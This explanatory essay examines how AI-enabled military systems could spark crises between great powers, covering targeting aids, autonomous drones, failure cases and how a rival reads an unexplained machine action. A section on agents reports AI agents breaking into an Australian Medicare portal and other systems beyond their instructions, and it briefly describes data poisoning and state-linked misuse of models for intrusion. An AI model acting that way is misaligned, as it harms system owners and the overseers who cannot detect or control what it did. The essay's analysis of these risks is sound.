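# AI military crises between great powers, and the case for agreeing rules before one occurs

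## What an AI military crisis is and how militaries use AI now

An AI military crisis is a confrontation between states in which an AI-enabled military system creates or increases the danger of war. In a crisis, leaders see important interests at stake, have little time to decide and face a higher chance of war. An AI-enabled military system is any weapon, sensor, cyber tool or planning tool in which AI does part of the perceiving, advising or acting. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) defines AI broadly, as systems that perform tasks which normally require human intelligence, such as perception and reasoning. Under this definition, military uses of AI range from software that counts vehicles in a satellite picture to a drone that picks its own target.

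The danger is greatest between great powers, the states with worldwide military reach, chiefly the United States, China and Russia. All three have nuclear weapons, so a fight between any two could end in nuclear use. No public evidence shows that an AI-enabled system has yet started a crisis between them, but such systems are used daily in two wars.

### How a conflict escalates

Escalation is an increase in the violence or reach of a conflict, whether or not anyone wants it. It is deliberate when leaders knowingly choose it, as President Trump did when he ordered the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

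Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not realise it is crossing a line for its rival. Suppose an air force bombs a radar that it takes for ordinary air defence but that also feeds the rival's nuclear warning network. The pilots hit their intended target, but the rival interprets the strike as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear attack and responds accordingly.

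Accidental escalation starts from an event that nobody in authority intended. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan after what India called a technical malfunction. It killed no one and Pakistan did not strike back, but a counter-strike would have been accidental escalation. AI blurs the categories somewhat, because a machine can fire by accident after someone deliberately sent it out with permission to fire.

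How far such an event spreads depends partly on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Two hostile states can have it if each knows that enough of its forces would survive an attack to retaliate. They lose it when either begins to fear that it will be unable to retaliate if it waits.

Much of that fear concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2024 to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

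States can reduce these dangers mainly through arms control, which limits the development, number, deployment or use of weapons, and confidence-building measures, which set no such limits. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, and counts the AI incident channel that the United States and China discussed in September 2026 as one. Because a hotline does not limit either side's forces, it is easier to agree on than a treaty, but also easier to ignore in a crisis.

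### Decision support and the war with Iran

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to people, who then decide. The best-documented one is the Maven Smart System, built for the Pentagon by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how it works. The software gathers satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An officer selects a box and compares the time, distance and fuel involved for each aircraft or missile that could reach it. The officer then orders the strike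 and watches its effects in the same program.

Maven began using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in late 2024. In the Iran war, according to press accounts relayed by The Decoder, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It reportedly also recommended weapons based on remaining stocks and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It has signed up other AI companies for its classified networks.

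In the war on Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times the number CSIS considers possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many officers worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long any of them looked at a target, but it does give a sense of the overall workload. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

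The staff savings predate the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children; Klare puts it at more than 170, most of them children. A preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, years after its conversion to civilian use. The same assessment described the school as an entry on an AI-generated target list that had lacked adequate human supervision, but officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In late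 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much the software contributed to the mistake, which a rival government would want to know within hours in a crisis between great powers.

It is also unclear what the speed has achieved. By July, O'Connor reports, the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and tankers in November. Despite claims that AI spares civilians, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of Maven in an earlier campaign, in Somalia, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

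Russia has a more modest counterpart called Svod, which gives officers from platoon level upwards a shared feed of maps, satellite images and reports on the air and ground situation. The Russian site www1.ru (2025) reported that one group of forces had tried it in combat and that the defence minister planned to extend it to every group by September 2026. It is not clear whether he met that date. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of command and control, judges that Svod mostly filters data and ranks targets by priority. That fits the doctrine described in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, under which AI forecasts and recommends while commanders keep formal authority.

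China's efforts are harder to judge because its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a major war since 1979. The PLA has a programme of "intelligentization", which AI Frontiers describes as using AI to help commanders attack the enemy's "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. A dedicated branch, the Information Support Force, is building a network to combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Mishra and colleagues say that researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This is good evidence of intent and investment, but little evidence of how the software would perform in combat, which Chinese commanders may not know either.

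### Autonomous weapons and the war in Ukraine

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that follows a stored route to stored coordinates is not autonomous in this sense, because people chose its target before launch. The difference is easy to miss in reports from Ukraine, where drones of all kinds dominate the fighting. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov attributes about 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But human pilots still fly most of the thousands of drones the two sides launch each day, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

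Militaries began using AI on drones because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often just before impact. Onboard software can keep tracking the target after the link fails. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI raised the strike accuracy of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent.

The use of AI drones grew quickly after that. When Ukraine raided Russian bomber bases in June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet fielding them at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. That judgement is now out of date. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said Ukraine used more than 10,000 drones of a single type, the Hornet, in the three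 months to early September, or over 100 a day. The Hornet is a loitering munition, a drone that can search an area and then dive on what it finds. It has a range of more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Most of the Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, though Hornets are still a small share of all the drones in the air.

Russia has probably gone as far as any country in removing the human operator from its drones. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found an onboard computer capable of running perception and decision software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes from this, and from the drones' behaviour in combat, that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system and keeps refining it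 despite civilian casualties. Russian claims about some other systems are less well supported. The makers of the Lancet munition say AI guides it precisely in its final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one such attack thought a human was steering. The drone swarms that the firm Kronshtadt has promoted since 2021 have not been seen at the front. Frontliner's *Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* lists a newer drone for 2026, the Geran-4, which finds and strikes targets on its own.

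US forces have less combat experience with such weapons, although the United States has the technology. An American company, Perennial Autonomy, makes the Hornet, and US Marines launched one at an exercise in California in July 2026. The US Navy is also introducing uncrewed surface vessels, which Mishra and colleagues present as a way to extend its reach into contested waters without risking sailors. China wants to use AI-coordinated swarms to overwhelm an opponent's defences, but there is no public record of it using them in battle.

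### Early warning and cyber operations

Governments disclose much less about AI in early warning, the detection of an incoming attack. For individual aircraft, the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of US Air Force special operations, who credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

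Computers have automated parts of nuclear attack warning for decades, and US commanders have spoken openly of using AI to sort warning data faster while leaving the launch decision to people. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This offers limited reassurance, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects, and software that interprets a radar signal can shape a nuclear decision without making it. Russia inherited from the Soviet Union a partly automated system, Perimeter, designed to get launch orders through even if an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter predates modern AI, and Russia does not publish what it has added since.

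In cyber operations, which break into, disrupt or defend computer networks, AI can look for flaws, write attack code and carry out the steps of an intrusion. State-linked groups used it this way in two espionage cases from 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used a Chinese language model to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. US Cyber Command also has an AI programme but says little about its operations. The public does not know how far the United States, Russia or China has prepared AI tools to disable another's military networks, and the other two governments may not know either.

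### The patrol-boat incident

In a hypothetical case, State A and State B are nuclear-armed great powers. During a tense naval exercise, an uncrewed State A vessel mistakes a crewed State B patrol boat for an attacker and fires, killing four sailors. State A's commanders learn of it eleven minutes later.

This scenario requires no technology beyond what navies and drone makers are already fielding. For A, the shot is an accident, although A chose to send out a vessel that could fire. B has four dead and cannot inspect the vessel's software. B's commanders may well hear about the shot before A's do. If they call A within those eleven minutes, the people they reach will truthfully say they know nothing about it, but they would say the same if they were hiding something.

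The argument is that governments should agree rules for such an event before it happens. Once the sailors are dead, A has reason to favour rules that excuse malfunctions, B has reason to favour rules that punish them, and both will be negotiating with their forces on alert. Before the event, neither knows whether it will own the vessel or the patrol boat, so each has reason to want rules it could accept in either position on whom to call, what to disclose and how long to hold fire. The opposing view is that governments rarely accept limits on a useful weapon until it has frightened them, and that rules written for an imagined incident may fit the real one badly.

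## How AI-enabled systems fail and cause incidents

The uncrewed vessel in the patrol-boat case fires because its software misidentifies what the sensors pick up. AI-enabled systems can also cause an incident when an adversary deceives them or when operators misunderstand what the systems are doing. A newer problem is that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, sometimes go beyond their instructions.

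### Misidentification

Most recognition software learns from thousands of images that engineers have labelled, for example as "truck" or "launcher". Training adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. In the field, the model takes a new image from a camera or radar and returns a label, with a score for how well the image fits. The score is reliable only while new images resemble the training images. Fog, snow, an odd viewing angle or a vehicle missing from the training images can all produce a wrong label, sometimes with a high score. An officer then sees that label on a screen, or an autonomous weapon uses it directly to select a target.

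According to 2024 Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, the Maven software correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then.

Early warning of nuclear attack is a harder case. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that machine learning needs very large data sets, which may not exist for rare events. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a warning model on tests and simulations.

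The rarity of real attacks also makes an accurate warning system less useful than it seems. Suppose a system assesses the sky once an hour and wrongly reports an attack in one assessment out of 10,000. It will produce a false alarm about every 14 months, or 88 in a century. If one real attack came in that century and the system detected it, about 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false. An officer who sees an alarm therefore has good reason to doubt it, but has very little time to check, and dismissing a real attack would be disastrous.

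Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellites detected heat from rocket engines, and computers on the ground classified whether a signal was a launch. The system reported one missile coming from the United States, then four more. The cause of these false alarms was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the designers had not allowed for.

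The machines detected and classified the apparent launches, and Petrov had to tell his superiors whether to believe the result. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches and that he distrusted the new system. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, calls him the last line of defence and worries that, as AI advances, people like him will no longer be in a position to stop such an error. "Last line" may be too strong, since Petrov could not launch anything himself and the Soviet leadership would still have had to order a strike. Moscow never published an inquiry, and the story rests mostly on the recollections of Petrov and one of his commanders, so nobody can say how close the alarm came to causing a war.

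### Deception by an adversary

In war, an opponent controls part of what sensors detect. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the available targets because the rest are under camouflage. Tricks that would not fool a person can also work on software. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes a test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a robot to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unnoticed, and all of them succeeded. Some somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot failed to detect them because its model had learned what walking people look like, and none of the Marines was walking normally.

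In a crisis between great powers, a false target may be more dangerous than a missed one, because it gives a commander a reason to shoot. In June 2021 someone fed false positions into the public system that tracks ships by their radio broadcasts. The tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. The false tracks had no consequences, but software that combines hundreds of feeds into one map could present such a track as fact. The forger could also be from outside the states that end up shooting.

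An opponent can also tamper with a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. The model then performs well in tests and fails only when a pattern the attacker chose appears. Its owner may not be able to tell this failure from an ordinary malfunction.

### Operators who misunderstand the system

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system automatically detected and tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew, who decided what this one was and whether to fire.

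Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded the right data. The airliner was climbing and broadcasting a civilian identification code, but the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because his equipment was still pointing there. Later analysts have suggested that the crew also confused the airliner with a different aircraft that was descending, because Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and its old number had passed to that aircraft.

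The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched two missiles on Rogers's order only seven minutes after the airliner took off. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the criteria for this class were too broad because they had to cover many types of missile. The descending Tornado met them. The battery received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft, probably because of a fault on board. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not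 arrived, so its crew could not easily check with anyone else. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, believing they were defending themselves.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's earlier book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had chosen only to prepare, whereas in the Tornado case people had accepted a wrong label and chosen to shoot.

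In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense against a barrage of missiles, but Iraq fired few, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually.

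None of these systems used modern machine learning, which limits the comparison. Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand, and investigators could later identify which ones the Tornado had matched. A trained model has no such list, so an inquiry into its mistakes would probably take longer and reach fewer firm conclusions.

The working arrangement does carry over. A sensor supplies a signal, software labels it, and a few people have minutes or less to act on the label. But CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) notes that shipboard defence systems, unlike American and Chinese nuclear command, do not require a human decision.

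These cases also make it hard to say what human control should consist of. The Tornado might have survived if the battery's crew had trusted their software less, as the usual warning about automation bias suggests, but more trust in the software aboard the Vincennes might have saved Flight 655. A person approved the shot in both cases, so a rule requiring only that approval would have changed nothing.

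### Agents that exceed their instructions

Soldiers can follow a loose order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from the think tank CNAS. In 2021 CNAS wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand such guidance. But today's language models can work from broad instructions, and companies use them to run agents. An agent receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. It tries a step, looks at the result and chooses another. If the permitted method fails, it may find one that nobody authorised, and if it has an internet connection, that may involve gaining access to someone else's computers.

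In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data.

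OpenAI first told Services Australia, the agency in charge, by email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. It later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials and internal files, run commands and written files of its own, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The company found no sign that the agent had reached medical records. Agent activity also affected the websites of three other Australian agencies but did not reach sensitive records. The Straits Times describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

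The damage was small, but the news travelled slowly:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
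| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In the patrol-boat case, State A's commanders have eleven minutes to learn what their own machine has done. That may be realistic for a gun, because people can hear it fire, but it looks optimistic for software.

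Australia's government was no better prepared for the news. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that procedures designed and tested for malicious attacks did not suit a novel incident. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early. The review criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also predicts more such incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

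In the espionage cases of 2025, people chose the targets and used AI to attack them. The Medicare portal breach was an accident because nobody at OpenAI chose the portal as a target, although the company did choose to run an agent on a live network without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". No military was involved, and Australia had no reason to suspect an American attack. China or Russia would be much more likely to suspect one if an agent accidentally entered one of their defence networks.

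### Whether AI has already caused a military incident

No government appears to have published an inquiry that names AI as a cause of a military incident in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is the strike on the Minab school in the Iran war. In September, American media reported findings from the Pentagon's unreleased investigation of the strike, which CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarised. The investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI.

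By this account, the error began long before the war. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

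Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. If the reports are right, people assumed that Maven was making a check that Palantir says was never part of its function, and the software did not itself mistake a school for a barracks. The Patriot officer similarly misjudged what an order to get ready would do. Maven may also have made the old entry look more reliable than it was. Klare describes how the system produced whole courses of action, and an officer could easily take such a finished plan as a sign that someone had examined the target.

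Other accounts blame people. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* faulted people working from outdated information, who had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but this does not show whether AI contributed, since a person also made the final decision about the Tornado.

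The official process has done little to resolve the matter. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that military leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. On the available evidence, reliance on AI probably contributed to the strike, but bad records contributed more. According to CCTV's summary, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, yet by late September it had still not said so publicly, a delay that matters for any rule on disclosure.

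### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties make serious accidents inevitable in some technologies. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. In a system with both, small faults eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

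Perrow was pessimistic about the usual remedies. Extra safety devices add parts, which creates more ways for parts to interact. He also thought that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and that an organisation cannot fully have both.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations seem to manage it. They studied air traffic control and US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with remarkably few disasters. These "high-reliability organisations", as the group called them, train constantly and study their near misses. In an emergency, whoever knows most takes charge, regardless of rank. The US Navy's submarine safety programme supports the argument. The Navy lost 16 submarines to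 non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began, and has lost no submarine certified under it since.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. In one of his examples, from the last day of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba towards Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon. The military had turned this radar towards Cuba only days earlier, as an additional safeguard.

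Kahn notes that hundreds of accidents have involved nuclear weapons, but none has led to a nuclear explosion. Defenders of high reliability can fairly cite this record, though avoiding disaster in several of those decades also depended on luck.

Perrow's theory seems to fit military AI better, mainly because a crisis between rivals removes the advantages of the organisations that the Berkeley group admired. Carrier crews repeat the same operations daily on equipment they know well. An AI-enabled system may behave differently after a software update, and its hardest test will be a crisis that nobody has practised. Cohen adds in *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* that connected AI components interact in ways operators cannot directly see, which makes an error harder to find and isolate. Competition also discourages careful testing, and CNAS observes that the pressure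 to field new weapons early has historically been highest just before and during wars.

The largest difference is that a carrier has one captain, whereas nobody is in charge of the combined system when the machines of two hostile states meet at sea or in a network. Neither state will tell the other about its near misses. A well-run navy can still reduce the number of accidents on its own side, and the submarine record suggests the reduction can be large. According to Perrow's theory, the remaining accidents do less harm where the coupling is looser, because people have time to step in. Keeping the Patriot launchers on standby in April 2003 was a modest example of loose coupling, which a single order undid.

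## How a rival state interprets an unexplained machine action

In the patrol-boat case, State B knows that an uncrewed State A vessel fired and that four sailors are dead, but not why the vessel fired. The software may have malfunctioned. Somebody may have acted without authority, such as a local commander who loosened the firing rules or a hacker who took over the controls. Or A's leaders may have ordered the attack. B should respond very differently to a malfunction than to the start of a war, but it can't tell which one it faces from the damage to the boat.

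### What the two governments can find out

B has fewer clues than usual because nobody is aboard the vessel. After a clash with a crewed ship, intelligence officers can look for an intercepted order, a panicked radio exchange or a sailor willing to talk. An autonomous vessel needs no order at the moment it fires, so radio silence fits both an accident and an attack programmed hours earlier. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, sees a similar problem in computer networks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports her argument that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and that the affected country would struggle to tell whether the action was accidental or ordered.

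A's leaders are only slightly better informed. They know whether they gave an order themselves, but they cannot tell at once whether a subordinate or an intruder gave one, or whether the software misread its sensors. The records needed to find out may be on the vessel, which B may have sunk or captured by then.

AI companies had similar trouble in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, according to Elmira's newsletter *Interruptrr*. OpenAI did not acknowledge the agent as its own until 21 July, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, a blog post for the security company CultureAI, that Anthropic and Meta also failed to detect their own agents' intrusions. A review of 141,000 past test runs and a tip from a testing partner revealed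 those cases.

Even when A finds out that its vessel fired by accident, B has little reason to believe it, since a guilty A would probably also call the shot an accident. Letting B's engineers examine the vessel would be more convincing, because a guilty A would be unlikely to offer this, but it would also expose how A's sensors and software work. Video and computer logs are easier to share but also easier to fake. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, warn that disinformation and synthetic media undermine crisis communication, though they add that AI-enabled monitoring may make events easier to observe. Trust between Washington and Beijing is already low, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, observes that neither accepts the other as a judge of intent.

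The explanations can also overlap. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Beijing said the wind had blown a civilian airship off course, while Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, later said it was a spy balloon but that high winds had probably carried it there. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the incident, which an American could easily have taken for guilt. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says such silences occur because nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

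### How far one shot should change B's mind

Bayes' rule gives the belief that B should hold after the shot, given what it believed before. The calculation needs the probability that B assigned to a deliberate attack beforehand, called the prior, and the probability of such a shot both with and without an attack. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let the shot have a probability of 0.9 if B is under deliberate attack and 0.02 if it is not. If the prior is p, B's belief in an attack after the shot should be:

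0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

In a calm year, B might put the chance of an attack during a naval exercise at 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 such exercises, A would attack in 100, and B would see a shot of this kind in 90 of those. The other 9,900 exercises would produce 198 accidental shots. Attacks would therefore account for 90 of the 288 shots, or about 31 per cent. B should be worried, but an accident is still the more likely explanation.

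In a crisis, B might put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. A would then attack in 2,000 of the 10,000 exercises and produce 1,800 shots, while the other 8,000 would produce only 160 accidental ones. After a shot, B should therefore raise its estimate to about 92 per cent. The software fault and the number of dead are the same in both cases, but the accident is far more dangerous in a crisis. In both cases, the probability of a shot is 0.9 if A is attacking and 0.02 if it is not. A shot therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 45, and an attack is the more likely explanation whenever B's initial estimate is above about 2.2 per cent.

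The figure of 0.9 is open to challenge. By the reasoning that Petrov applied to the five missiles in 1983, a state that wanted a war would probably not begin it by shooting at one patrol boat. If such a shot has a probability of only 0.1 under a deliberate attack, B's conclusions are much less alarming:

| B's belief in an attack before the shot | After the shot, if an attack makes it very likely (0.9) | After the shot, if an attack would rarely begin this way (0.1) |
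| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31% | 5% |
| 5% | 70% | 21% |
| 20% | 92% | 56% |
| 50% | 98% | 83% |

The accident rate matters just as much. Accidents also become more common in a crisis because more vessels are close together, but tripling their probability to 0.06 only lowers B's original crisis estimate from 92 to 79 per cent. A navy's claims that its machines are reliable make their rare accidents look deliberate. If A had persuaded the world that its vessels almost never make mistakes, B might put the probability of an accident at 0.002, and a single shot would then raise even the calm-year prior of 1 per cent to 82 per cent.

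B would find several accidents at once even harder to believe. If it treated two shots as independent events, the probability it assigns to an attack in a calm year would rise to 95 per cent. But vessels in one fleet often run the same software, so one fault could cause both shots, and the second would then add little evidence. The five launches that the Soviet system falsely reported in 1983 also had a single cause.

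### Why governments tend to see intent

Real governments do not reason so carefully. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis drew on psychology experiments and diplomatic history to propose that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. When another state's action harms them, they tend to believe the harm was intended. In the patrol-boat calculation, a government with these habits would start with too high a prior and underestimate how often its rival's machines and officers act without orders.

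One of Jervis's examples resembles the problem of AI agents. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own people were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy, so both grew more suspicious. A government whose software has exceeded its instructions could make the same two mistakes.

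People also treat evidence as proof of what they already expect, even when it fits another explanation equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic, and the course was consistent with that, so the invasion took them by surprise. Training can affect expectations too. In an experiment that Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, and naval officers may be similarly quick to see an attack.

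Suspicion is sometimes justified. Jervis points out that leaders may reasonably accept some needless tension if the alternative is to trust an aggressor, as Britain trusted Hitler in the 1930s. Also, if B excused every shot by A's machines as a malfunction, A could disguise real attacks as malfunctions.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why suspicion can be high even when neither side wants a war. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. State A might buy armed uncrewed vessels to protect its coast, but the same vessels could blockade State B's ports. If B buys some in response, A takes this as a sign of hostility.

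Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. On that view, a Soviet objection could only mean that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

Jervis also explains why two states with the same belief may act differently. A state that could survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, whereas Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not. Similarly, B might tolerate a 56 per cent chance that it is under attack if it is sure its forces would survive, but act on a 10 per cent chance if it is unsure.

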